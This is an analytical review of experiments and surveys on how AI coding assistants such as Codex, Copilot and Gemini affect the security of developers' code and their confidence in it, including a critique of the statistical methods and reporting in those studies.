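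This experiment did measure self-assessed security, on a scale from 1 to 5, and 58% of the ratings were 4 or 5. On the transactions, people with Copilot were generally more confident than people without it, which loosely matches their slightly higher scores. The researchers report no test of this. It is a hint of raised confidence, but not of Copilot making people overconfident, since the confidence and the security moved in the same direction. (The average solution still had five or six of the 12 weaknesses, so a rating of 4 was probably too generous with or without Copilot.)

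### Gemini and freelance developers

*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest and most recent of the three experiments. The researchers recruited people through the freelance marketplace Upwork and analysed data from 159 of them. These participants had an average of 6.5 years of programming experience, and 63 reported no security experience. One group of 53 used no AI, another 53 used the free version of Google's Gemini, and the remaining 53 used the paid version, which ran on a different model.

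Participants had to complete a web application in Python, using a toolkit called Flask. Its users register, log in, and add or delete links to their websites. The job advertisement didn't mention security or AI, but the task description asked participants to pay attention to security. They took 144 minutes on average.

Two researchers checked each program for five vulnerabilities and gave a point for each one it avoided. Besides SQL injection and insecure password storage, these were:

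- **Cross-site scripting:** the site puts a user's text into a page in a way that lets a browser run it as code.
- **Cross-site request forgery:** another website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request, and the application accepts it as deliberate.
- **Improper input validation:** the program accepts input without checking that it has the expected form.

The researchers scored only the 138 of 159 programs that worked. The average score was 1.81 out of 5 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini.

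### Why the p-value depends on the number of comparisons

Jost and colleagues used a regression to estimate the odds of avoiding a vulnerability, holding constant programming experience, security experience, workload and people's belief in their own security skills. The odds were 1.54 times as high with paid Gemini as without AI (p = 0.025), and 1.31 times as high with free Gemini (p = 0.18).

The p-value of 0.025 applies only if paid Gemini against no AI is the sole comparison. The three groups allow three comparisons, which raises the chance of a false alarm, as with the five Stanford tasks. Tukey's method raises the p-values to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. Multiplying 0.025 by three would give about 0.076. Tukey's method gives 0.065 because it accounts for the overlap between comparisons that share groups and so aren't independent.

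The corrected value is the right one to use here because Jost and colleagues set out to test whether the three groups differed, not whether paid Gemini was better than no assistant. A single test of all three groups gives a similar result (p = 0.077), so they were right to conclude that there was no significant difference.

The correction doesn't change the estimate, but widening the confidence interval to match Tukey's method gives a range of about 0.98 to 2.4 times the odds without AI. For free Gemini, the uncorrected interval is 0.88 to 1.93. So the experiment doesn't show that Gemini makes code more secure, but it is fairly good evidence that Gemini didn't make this kind of code much less secure. It is stronger evidence of this than the two C experiments, whose results are compatible with larger losses.

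The results should be read with some caution because of who was excluded from the analysis. The researchers first excluded 30 people who reported using the wrong tools or, in the Gemini groups, no AI. They then scored only working programs, which removed 12 people from the free group, six from the group without AI and only three from the paid group. If the people who failed were mostly weaker programmers, the free group's average makes it look slightly better than it was. The researchers also relied on participants to report which tools they used. Anyone in the control group who secretly used an assistant would make the groups look more alike.

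### Which vulnerabilities changed

The five vulnerabilities did not respond alike.

| Share of working programs with the vulnerability | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Improper input validation | 83% | 90% | 78% |

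To store passwords securely, a program adds a random "salt" to each password, so that identical passwords get different hashes, and saves only the hash, a scrambled value that is hard to reverse. Insecure storage fell by about 22 percentage points when participants used Gemini, and SQL injection fell by about 10 points. Jost and colleagues don't report statistical tests for individual vulnerabilities. A z-test on the password counts (19 of 47 programs stored passwords insecurely without AI, and 17 of 91 with it) gives a p-value of about 0.006, low enough to remain significant after correcting for five vulnerabilities. For SQL injection, the p-value is about 0.1.

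Gemini seems to have helped most with problems that developers already had in mind. When the researchers asked about good security practice, participants mentioned hashing most often, followed by SQL injection. Only four mentioned protecting against request forgery, and almost every program lacked that protection. Gemini didn't always store passwords securely on its own. One participant said its first answers stored them as plain text.

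Belief in one's own security skills did not predict secure code. Jost and colleagues measured this belief with a standard questionnaire, and people who scored one standard deviation higher had 0.92 times the odds of avoiding a vulnerability (p = 0.35). People with security experience did no better than people without it. However, an extra standard deviation of programming experience, about five years, was associated with 1.23 times the odds. That figure comes from the regression table and matches the 23% increase reported in the paper's text, although 1.43 also appears in the text shortly before.

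This questionnaire is about a person's general abilities, not a particular program. Jost and colleagues also measured self-assessed security, on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages were 5.23 without AI, 5.41 with free Gemini and 5.48 with paid Gemini. These differences are small, and Jost and colleagues report no significance test. The differences are also in the same direction as those in the security scores, so they aren't evidence that Gemini made people overconfident. But all three averages are well above the middle of the scale, while the typical program avoided only two of the five vulnerabilities.

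### Can differences between the experiments explain the results?

*Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026) reviews 24 studies and finds a similar mixture of improvements and risks. The studies used very different tasks and measures, which is also a problem with the four experiments on security.

| Experiment | Assistant | Task | Did the researchers mention security? | Security with the assistant | Self-assessed security |
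|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | Codex (davinci) | Five short tasks in Python, JavaScript and C | Called the problems "security-related" | Lower on four tasks, equal on one | Measured |
| Sandoval and colleagues | Codex (cushman) | Linked list in C | Only as one thing they might measure | About the same | Not measured |
| Asare and colleagues | Copilot | Two problems in C | Asked for secure code | No significant difference | Measured |
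| Jost and colleagues | Gemini, free or paid | Web application in Python | Asked for attention to security | Slightly higher, not significantly | Measured |

Asare and colleagues think the most important difference between their experiment and the two earlier ones is that each tested a different tool. This doesn't easily explain why the two Codex experiments disagree. If better models write safer code, the weaker model should have caused the greater loss of security, but the loss appeared with the stronger one. Perhaps the stronger model's answers were complete enough for people to copy whole, while the New York students got a few lines at a time and still wrote most of the code themselves. However, Gemini can also produce whole functions, and participants estimated that they adopted 57% of its suggestions, without any apparent loss of security.

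Only the comparison of free and paid Gemini changes the model and keeps the task the same. The difference was far from significant (p = 0.68), but that doesn't rule out a large difference between Gemini and a model from 2022.

The choice of programming language may partly explain why the results differ. Perry and colleagues point out that the New York experiment used only C, and that their own C task also gave mixed results, so the experiments hardly disagree about C. The high error rate in both groups might explain the C results, and Sandoval suggests that results could differ for web applications, where other vulnerabilities matter more. Jost and colleagues later tested a Python web application and found no loss of security. But three of the four tasks on which Stanford's assisted group did worse were also in Python, so language can't explain all of the difference.

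The Stanford and Gemini experiments can be compared more closely on SQL injection. In Stanford's final results, 21% of the control group gave insecure answers to the database task, compared with 36% of the assisted group. In the Gemini experiment, 21% of the programs written without AI had the vulnerability, compared with 11% of those written with it. The newer model may not be the reason for these opposite results, because Stanford's control group had only 14 people, many of the Stanford participants hardly knew JavaScript, and everyone in the Gemini experiment had listed Python as a skill.

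The linked-list task gives some support to the idea that an assistant helps more with harder problems. Students with an assistant wrote fewer severe weaknesses in the function that removes duplicates (0.93 on average, against 1.67 without one), which involves fairly complicated logic. But they wrote more in the function that updates an item (3.67, against 2.71), which had one of the highest rates in both groups. In the Stanford experiment, the C task took by far the longest and showed no difference between the groups. These results don't fit any simple ordering from easy to hard, and nobody has deliberately varied the difficulty of a task.

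Most participants at Stanford, New York University and Waterloo were students, so being a student can't explain why those three studies disagree. Experience might still change the effect of an assistant. In the Gemini experiment, people without security experience averaged 1.80 without AI and 2.68 with the paid version, while people with such experience went from 1.81 to 2.00. This is the opposite of what we'd expect if assistants mainly misled inexperienced people. But each average for the inexperienced rests on about 20 people, and the difference between the two gains (0.7 points) has a standard error of about 0.5 and wasn't tested in the regression.

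**Asking for security.** People who know that security matters may check their code more, and may ask the assistant for secure code. That could explain the results for Copilot and Gemini. It doesn't explain why the New York students did no worse with an AI assistant, since they were asked only to make the functions work. However, they had heard at recruitment that the researchers might measure security issues, among other things. None of the four experiments gave a security instruction to only some participants, so its effect remains unknown.

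Differences in scoring could explain some of the disagreement between experiments. The linked-list results show that the choice of denominator can reverse the direction of a small difference, and a strict definition of "secure" can hide a difference altogether. Perry and colleagues mainly reported the share of answers that were fully secure. By that standard, at most seven of the 138 working programs in the Gemini experiment could have counted as secure, because the other 131 were vulnerable to request forgery, and the improvement in password storage would not have shown up. Researchers can examine this explanation without a new experiment by applying several rubrics to the same code, if they have access to the programs. Sandoval and colleagues published theirs, but Jost and colleagues withheld theirs to protect participants' privacy.

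Small experiments often give different results by chance, which is a plausible explanation for the differences among the experiments with Codex and Copilot. The loss of security in the Stanford experiment was uncertain (p = 0.056 across all tasks), the Copilot experiment could detect only a very large effect, and the confidence interval for the linked-list experiment includes a moderate increase in weaknesses.

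Chance is a less convincing explanation for the gap between the Stanford and Gemini experiments. Across the five Stanford tasks, 31 of 165 assisted answers were fully secure, compared with 23 of 70 in the control group, so an assisted answer had a little less than half the odds of being secure. In the Gemini experiment, the odds of avoiding a vulnerability were 1.3 to 1.5 times as high with the assistant. These are different measures, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is wide enough that the effect probably did differ between the experiments. However, the experiments used different models, tasks, participants, instructions and scoring, and the data can't show which of these was responsible.

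## Are developers overconfident without an AI assistant too?

The experiments with Codex, Copilot and Gemini provide more evidence about code security than about developers' confidence. Mousavi and colleagues measured both in professionals who each did one task with an assistant and another without. Most of them called their code secure whether or not they had help, but none of the programs the researchers scored was fully secure.

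### One task with Copilot and one without

The researchers recruited Java developers with at least a year of experience through Freelancer, an online marketplace. Forty-nine did the tasks, but the researchers excluded five for breaking the rules, for example by apparently using AI when they were supposed to work alone. The remaining 44 had two hours for two tasks and knew that the researchers would judge their code for correctness and security.

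The secure-connection task was to write a function that opens an encrypted connection to a server. The OAuth task was to let a desktop application count the unread messages in a user's Gmail inbox. (With OAuth, people can give an application access to their Google account without telling it their password.)

Half of the developers had GitHub Copilot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, for the secure-connection task, and the other half had it for the OAuth task. For the task without Copilot, they had only the web. In each half, 11 people started with one task and 11 with the other, in case they were tired by the second task or had learned something from the first. This crossover design produced 22 solutions to each task with Copilot and 22 without.

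As in the earlier Copilot experiment, nobody did the same task twice, so each task's results compare two different groups of 22 people. But every developer gave one rating with Copilot and one without, so when the two tasks are added together, a developer's habit of giving high or low ratings affects both sides equally. Mousavi and colleagues analysed the tasks separately, so their own statistical tests lack this balance.

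### More working programs, but no secure ones

Copilot helped developers work faster and finish more often. Everyone completed the secure-connection task, in 14 minutes on average with Copilot and 26 without. On the OAuth task, 20 of the 22 developers with Copilot produced working code (91%), compared with 10 of the 22 without it (45%), and the average time was 23 minutes with Copilot and 62 without. Copilot's effect on whether developers produced working code was statistically significant after adjustment for their backgrounds (p = 0.007).

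The two reviewers looked for nine kinds of mistakes and found at least one in every program they scored. Developers made similar mistakes with and without Copilot. On the secure-connection task, 19 developers without Copilot and 18 with it used an outdated version of the encryption protocol or didn't specify a version. Two without Copilot and one with it wrote code that accepts any certificate, the digital document a server uses to prove its identity, so an attacker could pose as the server with a forged certificate. On the OAuth task, two developers without Copilot sent data unencrypted, and nobody with Copilot did.

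The table shows how the developers rated their own code after each task, with the published percentages converted into numbers of people.

| Task | Said it was insecure | Neutral | Said it was secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure connection, without Copilot | 3 | 2 | 17 |
| Secure connection, with Copilot | 1 | 7 | 14 |
| OAuth, without Copilot | 5 | 3 | 14 |
| OAuth, with Copilot | 2 | 3 | 17 |
| Both tasks, without Copilot | 8 | 5 | 31 |
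| Both tasks, with Copilot | 3 | 10 | 31 |

The first row is the best evidence of overconfidence without an assistant. All 22 programs worked, and the reviewers scored every one. None of the programs was secure, but 17 of the 22 developers believed theirs was. Having Copilot write the code can't explain their overconfidence, because they wrote it without Copilot. The sample is small, but the 95% confidence interval for the share of developers who were overconfident is still about 57% to 90%.

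### Did Copilot add to the overconfidence?

Whether developers were more confident with Copilot depends on which answers one counts. Only three developers said their code was insecure when they had used Copilot, compared with eight when they had not. This points in the same direction as the Stanford finding that people with an assistant were more confident in their insecure code. But the number who said their code was secure was 31 in both conditions, and on the secure-connection task it was lower with Copilot. Developers gave more neutral answers when they had used Copilot. Perhaps some of them felt unable to judge code they hadn't written, which would be sensible.

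Mousavi and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of Copilot on self-assessment. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p-values of about 0.6 for one task (three doubters against one) and 0.4 for the other (five against two). Combining the tasks in a test that accounts for each person's two answers would give a p-value between 0.06 and 0.23, depending on how many of the three people who doubted their Copilot code also doubted their other program. The difference would not be significant in any of these cases, but it isn't negligible.

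Another problem with the counts for the OAuth task is that they include confidence ratings for programs that did not fully work. These made up 12 of the 22 programs written without Copilot, compared with two of those written with it. Developers have good reason not to call a program secure if it doesn't work, so those without Copilot might have been less confident simply because more of them had failed, even if Copilot had no effect on how people judge security. On the secure-connection task, where everyone succeeded, the average rating was just under 4 out of 5 in both groups.

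However, the equal totals of 31 don't prove that Copilot leaves confidence unchanged. With only 44 ratings in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed an increase of 10 or 15 percentage points in the share of developers who call their code secure. The result is compatible with both a modest version of the Stanford finding and no effect.

Copilot doubled the number of working OAuth programs from 10 to 20, and all of them were insecure by the reviewers' standard. People are unlikely to approve a program that doesn't run, so an assistant that gets more programs working can increase the amount of insecure code they approve, even if it makes each program no less secure and its author no more confident.

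### Is "fully secure" too strict a standard?

Every program failed the security review, so every claim to have written secure code counts as wrong. This would be unfair if the reviewers required precautions that few professionals consider necessary. The best way to test this objection is to examine the checks that every solution missed, particularly hostname verification in the secure-connection task and PKCE in the OAuth task.

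Hostname verification confirms that the certificate belongs to the server the program meant to contact. Without it, an attacker who can intercept the connection can present a genuine certificate for a different website, and the program will accept it and send its encrypted data to the attacker. That is a serious defect in a function meant to connect securely to a particular server, so the requirement seems fair. Mousavi and colleagues point out that Java's tools validate certificates by default but leave hostname verification to the developer, which probably explains why nobody did it.

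Google first gives an application a temporary code, which the application exchanges for access to an account. PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) makes the application prove during this exchange that it is the one that originally asked for access, which stops another program from using an intercepted code. Mousavi and colleagues cite PKCE as current best practice, but an attacker needs some way to intercept the code, and a competent developer might reasonably not know about PKCE. Copilot didn't suggest it even when the researchers later asked for security improvements.

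Another OAuth requirement is debatable. The reviewers counted it as a mistake to store the application's secret, which identifies the application to Google, in the source code or in an unencrypted file. But a desktop program has to include its secret, so a determined user can probably extract it however the developer stores it. For these reasons, the OAuth results are weaker evidence of overconfidence than the secure-connection results.

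Even if the reviewers had ignored hostname verification on the secure-connection task, at most three of the 22 programs written without Copilot, and at most four of those written with it, would have been secure, because of the protocol-version mistake. At least 14 of the 17 developers without Copilot who said their code was secure would still have been wrong, as would at least 10 of the 14 with Copilot who said so.

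If the reviewers had ignored the protocol version as well as hostname verification, accepting any certificate would have been the only remaining mistake, and 20 programs without Copilot and 21 with it would have passed. That is more than the number of developers who said their code was secure, so the group would have looked underconfident. Some leniency about the version might be justified, since the reviewers counted a missing version together with an outdated one, and leaving it out does harm only where the default is insecure. But ignoring hostname verification is hard to justify, and the lack of it is enough to make every program insecure.

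### Overconfidence before AI assistants

Many of these developers use Copilot in their daily work, which might affect how they judge code even when it is switched off. An experiment from before such tools were available avoids this problem. *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2017) reported on 256 Python developers who did short encryption tasks, each using one of five software libraries. The instructions described an app for people who collect sensitive information in dangerous places, which made the need for security clear. Afterwards, the researchers showed the developers their own code and asked whether it was secure, deliberately leaving "secure" undefined.

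In 78 of 396 working solutions (19.7%), the developer believed the code was secure but the researchers found that it wasn't. This is far below the 77% on Mousavi and colleagues' secure-connection task without Copilot, but the difference doesn't show that developers used to be better judges. Developers can make this mistake only when their code is insecure, and most of the working encryption code in the older experiment was secure (70% or 79%, depending on the type of encryption). The exception was a task on validating certificates, where no working solution was secure.

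Developers also copied insecure code before they had AI. Eleven of the participants chose DES, an outdated cipher, and nine of them named blog posts or answers on the programming forum Stack Overflow that contained insecure examples. *From Preventive to Reactive* notes that earlier research had found that the sources developers consult affect which vulnerabilities they introduce. This matters for interpreting the newer experiments, because a control group with web access isn't relying only on its own knowledge.

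Other control groups mostly fit the same pattern, including the freelancers without AI in the Gemini experiment. The exception is the encryption task at Stanford, where the two or three control participants who wrote insecure code tended to doubt its security.

There is little evidence on which developers are most likely to be overconfident. Acar and colleagues found that people with a security background had 1.65 times the odds of wrongly believing their code was secure, though this could easily be chance (p = 0.13). Jost and colleagues saw a tendency for freelancers with security experience to write less secure code, and suggest that confidence in their skills might have made them pay less attention. Their data offer little support for this, since participants' belief in their skills did not predict how secure their code was. By contrast, the less experienced programmers in Mousavi and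 colleagues' study tended to misjudge their code, but again the difference wasn't significant.

### Developers also misjudge how much AI speeds them up

Developers who work with AI can misjudge their speed as well as the security of their code. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial on speed run by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned, with even odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

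Before the tasks, the developers predicted that AI would reduce their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had done so by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

The developers' own time reports for each task showed a slowdown, yet they still believed they had been faster. Using the tools during the trial had barely changed their minds. Economists and machine-learning experts who hadn't taken part made even larger errors, predicting reductions in task time of 39% and 38%. So the mistake didn't depend on how working with AI felt, and may have come mostly from prior expectations.

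The developers were much better at judging which tasks would take longer. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. So a person can tell easy tasks from hard ones well and still be wrong about what AI contributes. Similarly, developers might overrate the security of all their code but still know which parts are riskier. Mousavi and colleagues' experiment can't test this, because nobody in it wrote fully secure code.

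The parallel supports the general idea that using an assistant doesn't automatically correct false beliefs about its effects. If people misjudge their speed even with a record of the time, they probably wouldn't reliably notice a change in security, which usually has no visible effect while they work. But the trial can't show that AI causes overconfidence about security, because it didn't examine security. Developers also have to imagine doing the same task without AI to estimate how much time it saved, whereas they only have to judge the program in front of them to say whether it is secure. And the error about speed was specifically about AI, while developers overrated the security of code they had written without it.

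The slowdown may not apply to newer tools. METR started a second experiment with a larger group in August 2025, but in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) consider the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for this reason, which probably removed the tasks where AI would have helped most. METR (2026) estimates that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown, though the researchers believe AI was speeding developers up by then.

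Self-reports are still much higher than those estimates. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, which would mean 67% less time. These were different people doing different work, so the gap doesn't measure how much they exaggerated. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. They may have answered more accurately because they knew about the earlier trial, or they may have overcorrected. METR leans towards the first explanation but had no independent measurement of the staff's work to check it against.

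## Why does insecure AI-written code pass developers who say they distrust it?

Few developers fully trust AI-written code, yet many don't always check it. In the *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) from Sonar, which sells code-checking software, 96% of developers said they do not fully trust AI code to be functionally correct, but only 48% said they always check it before committing it (recording the change in the project's history).

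### What developers say about trust and checking

Sonar surveyed 1,149 people in October 2025, all of whom had used AI at work in the past year. They rated statements on a five-point scale, and both headline figures depend on how many chose "completely agree". Only 4% completely agreed that they trust AI code to be functionally correct. The headline figure of 96% covers everyone who chose one of the other four answers. Each of those answers got between 17% and 31%, so the 96% includes a sizeable group who somewhat trust the code.

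The 48% also leaves out people who usually check. When asked whether they always check AI code before committing it, another 27% seem to have chosen "somewhat agree", and 14% disagreed. In a separate question, 95% said they put at least some effort into reviewing, testing and correcting the AI's output, so most of the other 52% check some of the time. Sonar (2026) shortened the result to "Only 48% Verify It" in its press release headline, and ITPro's *So much for 'trust but verify'* reports in its headline that nearly half of developers "don't check" AI code. The answers don't support this stronger wording, which benefits Sonar because it sells code checking.

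In *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* (2026), Sonar thanks members of its user community for taking part. People who already use a code checker probably check code more than the average developer, so the survey may overstate how common checking is.

At least 48% of respondents neither fully trust the code nor always check it, since at most 4% fully trust it and 52% don't always check it. Skipping a check isn't always careless, because some of the code is for prototypes that nobody will release, and checking takes effort. Of the respondents, 38% said AI code is harder to review than a colleague's, while 27% said it is easier. The trust question was also about whether the code works, and a developer could doubt that without having thought about security.

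For *My Code Is Less Secure with Gen AI* (2025), Kudriavtseva, Hotak and Gadyatskaya of Leiden University surveyed 105 people, about half of whom were not professional developers, between May and July 2024. When asked how confident they were in the security of AI code compared with code they wrote themselves, 25% of respondents were somewhat or very confident, 43% were not confident, and 32% were neutral.

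People were more favourable about the specific tools they used. Of those who used GitHub Copilot, 46% were confident in the security of its code and 20% were not. For ChatGPT the figures were 34% and 33%. The more favourable answers may be due to the wording, since only the general question asked developers to compare AI-written code with their own.

Stack Overflow's much larger annual survey (2025) found that 46% of developers distrusted the accuracy of AI tools, 33% trusted it, and 3% trusted it highly. The 2026 edition, which came out on 6 October, had 30,903 valid responses, according to Libnanews' *Developers* (2026). The respondents were volunteers whom Stack Overflow recruited through channels including its site, blog and mailing list. Almost half said they trust AI when they can easily verify its work, and 6.6% said they trust it for important decisions.

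Some developers think the AI writes better code than they do. IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026) reports on a survey of 28,945 developers by JetBrains, which makes programming tools and sells an AI assistant. Of those with one or two years of experience, 60% rated the AI's solutions as slightly or clearly better than their own, compared with 47% of those with at least 16 years. Many developers therefore seem to trust AI for some purposes and not others.

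### Distrusting the assistant but trusting one's own review

Developers who distrust an assistant can still trust a program it helped write if they rely on their own review. Suppose a developer correctly believes that 40% of an assistant's code is insecure, and also believes that they catch and fix 90% of the insecure code when they review it. They will expect 0.40 × 0.10 = 4% of their finished code to be insecure. If they actually catch only 20%, the true figure is 0.40 × 0.80 = 32%. This developer is overconfident about the finished code because they overrate their own review.

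More distrust would barely change this estimate. If the same developer believed that 60% of the assistant's code was insecure, they would expect 6% of their finished code to be insecure instead of 4%.

Many developers seem to rely on their own review. In the Leiden survey, 82% recommended thoroughly reviewing and understanding all AI code before using it, and 44% said they spend more time on security review of AI code than of their own. The advice is sensible, but the survey did not test how much the extra time catches. Developers who have just spent an hour reviewing code probably also feel entitled to be more confident in it.

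Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, says in TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* that developers' scepticism "now acts as a critical safeguard". Scepticism is a safeguard only if it makes developers look at the code and they recognise what is wrong. We can't learn whether either happens from a survey of attitudes, so it helps to watch developers at work.

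### Fourteen engineers and a coding agent

For *From Preventive to Reactive*, researchers at three universities interviewed 15 professional software engineers, then watched 14 of them program with Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other engineer had no time for the coding part. The researchers recruited participants through professional contacts between November 2025 and January 2026, and none had more than five years of experience.

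The interview came first and covered how the engineers handle security, whether they trust AI code, and whether an assistant had ever given them something insecure. Most rated their trust in AI between 4 and 7 out of 10, and most said they did not fully trust it with security-sensitive work. One said he treats the AI like a slightly junior colleague, whose work he trusts but not completely.

Then each engineer chose a programming task, and one did all three:

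- **Profile update:** write the part of a web service that lets users change their display name and biography.
- **New project:** set up a basic server with configuration settings and a page that reports whether it is running.
- **Upload bug:** find out why files sometimes end up in the wrong user's folder when several people upload at once, and fix it.

None of the tasks mentioned security, because the researchers wanted to see whether the engineers would raise it themselves. None of the 14 included a security requirement in their first prompt, although some had just discussed the relevant risks in the interview. (One passage in the paper says that 12 of the 14 left security out, but the abstract and several other passages say all of them did.)

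Only two engineers caught a security problem that the task hadn't pointed out. One of them had chosen the profile task, where the example request looks roughly like this:

`{"user_id": 123, "display_name": "Example Name", "bio": "Example Bio"}`

The AI's code took the user number from the request and updated that profile, so anyone could change the number from 123 to 124 and edit someone else's profile. A secure program would get the number from the user's login session, or at least check that the number in the request matches the one in the session. The engineer, who had been working for about two years, saw immediately that this check was missing, while more senior participants missed critical problems.

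The AI was following the task, since the example request included the user number. The code met the stated requirements, but they didn't specify who should be allowed to perform the action.

The other engineer had chosen the upload bug. After fixing it, he asked the AI about other security concerns, and it mentioned denial-of-service attacks, in which someone overloads a service with requests. He said he hadn't thought of that. Although he asked the question, the AI identified the problem, so only one of the 14 engineers caught an unstated problem by reading the code.

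The upload task may contain another trap. The faulty function writes every upload to the same temporary file before moving it into the user's folder, so a second upload can overwrite the first before the move. Giving each upload its own temporary file fixes this. But the function also builds the final path from the uploaded file's name. Unless another part of the program cleans the name, one containing ".." could lead outside the user's folder, much like the path in the Stanford folder task. An engineer could fix the reported bug and test it with many simultaneous uploads without noticing the risk in the file name.

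The other 12 engineers either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with output that still had vulnerabilities. One of them said he was satisfied for the purposes of the research but "in actual job life, I wouldn't be". His comment is a good reason not to treat 12 in 14 as the failure rate at work. The engineers also had little time for review, because the interviews took an average of 35 minutes out of sessions that lasted 45 to 60.

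### What can 15 people show?

The observations show that an engineer can discuss a risk and then leave it out of a prompt minutes later. A few clear cases are enough to establish that this happens. The evidence is stronger because the engineers talked about security first, which should have made them more likely to mention it in their prompts.

Fifteen people are too few to show how common the behaviour is. The 14 engineers weren't a random sample. Even if they had been, the fact that none of them mentioned security in their first prompt would be compatible with up to 23% of developers doing so. Two of the 14 caught an unstated problem, which would be compatible with anywhere from 2% to 43% of developers catching one.

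The conclusion about experience is weaker still. The researchers grouped participants by whether they started work before AI assistants were widely available, while the assistants were spreading, or afterwards, and found that this did not reliably predict who caught problems. One of six participants in the earliest group caught problems, compared with one of four in the middle group and none of the four in the latest group who did a task. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed even a large effect of experience.

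The grouping is also doubtful. The earliest group was supposed to have started work before 2022, but three of its six members had only two or three years of experience in late 2025 or early 2026. One of those three was the engineer who asked the AI about remaining security concerns.

The title refers to a shift from preventing security problems while writing code to looking for them afterwards. Some participants said in interviews that they think less about security while coding than they used to, which supports this. But nobody did the tasks without an AI, so the coding sessions can't show that the assistant caused the shift. Some of these engineers might have left out the same checks when writing by hand.

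### Working code looks safe

Developers may miss defects because they treat working code as good code. An engineer in the study said, "If it runs and tests pass, I usually just commit it." Another called testing "the main thing for AI stuff". But such tests seldom reveal vulnerabilities.

Readable code may reassure people in the same way. The Leiden researchers asked participants to rank what matters for security when they review AI code, and they ranked clear, understandable code first, ahead of the absence of known vulnerabilities. Clarity makes mistakes easier to find, but a clearly written function can still let every user edit every profile. Many developers are aware of the general problem, as 61% in Sonar's survey agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable.

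This explanation fits the Stanford participant who submitted an insecure signing function once the tests passed, but it isn't specific to AI. Most of the professionals in Mousavi and colleagues' experiment also wrongly trusted a working connection they had written without Copilot. The interview evidence is also self-reported, so it may not show why a developer missed a particular defect.

### Requests that leave out security

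The engineers in the sessions asked for features, and the assistants supplied them. Participants in the Stanford experiment rarely mentioned security in their prompts either. *From Preventive to Reactive* attributes the problem to the way people use these tools: a developer describes what the program should do, and the assistant supplies it. The description often omits who may use a function or what happens when someone misuses it.

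A missing security requirement in the prompt explains why the assistant writes insecure code but not, on its own, why the developer accepts it. It could also affect the review, if developers check the code against what they asked for. For example, a developer who asked for a way to update profiles will see that the code updates profiles. This seems plausible, but it can't be confirmed from the sessions, because an engineer who forgot about security would also leave it out of both the prompt and the review.

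The task descriptions may also have contributed. They contained no security requirements, so an engineer who followed them closely would have left security out of the prompt. Task descriptions in real jobs may also omit these requirements, but some companies have standing rules or templates that supply them. One participant said he normally gives the AI a detailed template about the application before he asks for anything.

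Asking an AI assistant for secure code also doesn't guarantee it, as the flawed path check in the Stanford study showed. There is some evidence, though, that security prompts and warnings reduce the use of insecure AI code.

### Reading instead of writing

A developer who writes the profile function by hand has to decide where the user number comes from, which is a natural time to ask whether the user is allowed to change that profile. When an assistant writes the function, the decision is already in the code, and the developer has to notice it while reading.

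Missing code is especially hard to notice. A line that sends a password unencrypted can look wrong to a reader, but to catch a missing permission check, the reader has to know that the code needs one and see that it isn't there.

Several engineers described thinking less while they code. One said, "I become lazy with AI tools", and admitted that he overlooks things and doesn't read line by line. Another said he used to think through unusual cases more. Developers also have a lot of AI-written code to read. Respondents to Sonar's survey estimated that AI had written or significantly assisted 42% of the code they commit.

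Some developers expect code review, in which a colleague looks at the change, to catch problems. "That's what code review is for," said one engineer. This could explain why some people commit code they haven't fully checked. Relying on review is risky unless the colleague looks for security problems instead of assuming that the author already has. Another participant blamed executives who push AI without understanding its weaknesses, which would leave developers less time to read the code.

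Developers may well think about security later when they use an assistant, but the main weakness of this explanation is that they don't seem to write much more secure code without one. In the New York experiment, the students' own lines had about as many weaknesses as the assistant's suggestions, and the professionals in Mousavi and colleagues' study made similar mistakes with and without Copilot.

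Some developers say they take more care with AI code. In the Leiden survey, 61% said they are more cautious about releasing AI code than their own, and 13% said they aren't. In Sonar's survey, 37% of respondents said their organisations had become more rigorous about code security because of AI. These are self-reports, and the Leiden researchers acknowledge that people may want to look good, but the answers suggest that at least some developers still read AI code carefully.

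### Do assistants keep developers away from warnings?

Perry and colleagues attribute the insecure signing answers in the Stanford study partly to the assisted group not reading the documentation. The engineers in *From Preventive to Reactive* similarly reported that they now ask an AI for much of what they used to get from official documentation, forum answers, video tutorials and blogs. If the AI provides the code without the warning that appeared next to it in those sources, the developer doesn't learn that there is something to check.

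But developers haven't abandoned other sources. ITmedia's *PythonでもSQLでもない* (2026) reports that in the latest Stack Overflow survey, 83% of respondents use online search and 70% use AI agents when they first tackle a technical problem, so at least 53% use both. Of those learning a new language or skill, 58.9% used technical documentation and 52.7% used AI tools. These figures don't measure whether developers who already have a working answer from an AI go on to read the documentation, which is what matters here.

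The effect also depends on what developers would use without the assistant. If they would otherwise copy an insecure forum answer, the assistant may improve the code, and password storage did improve in the Gemini experiment.

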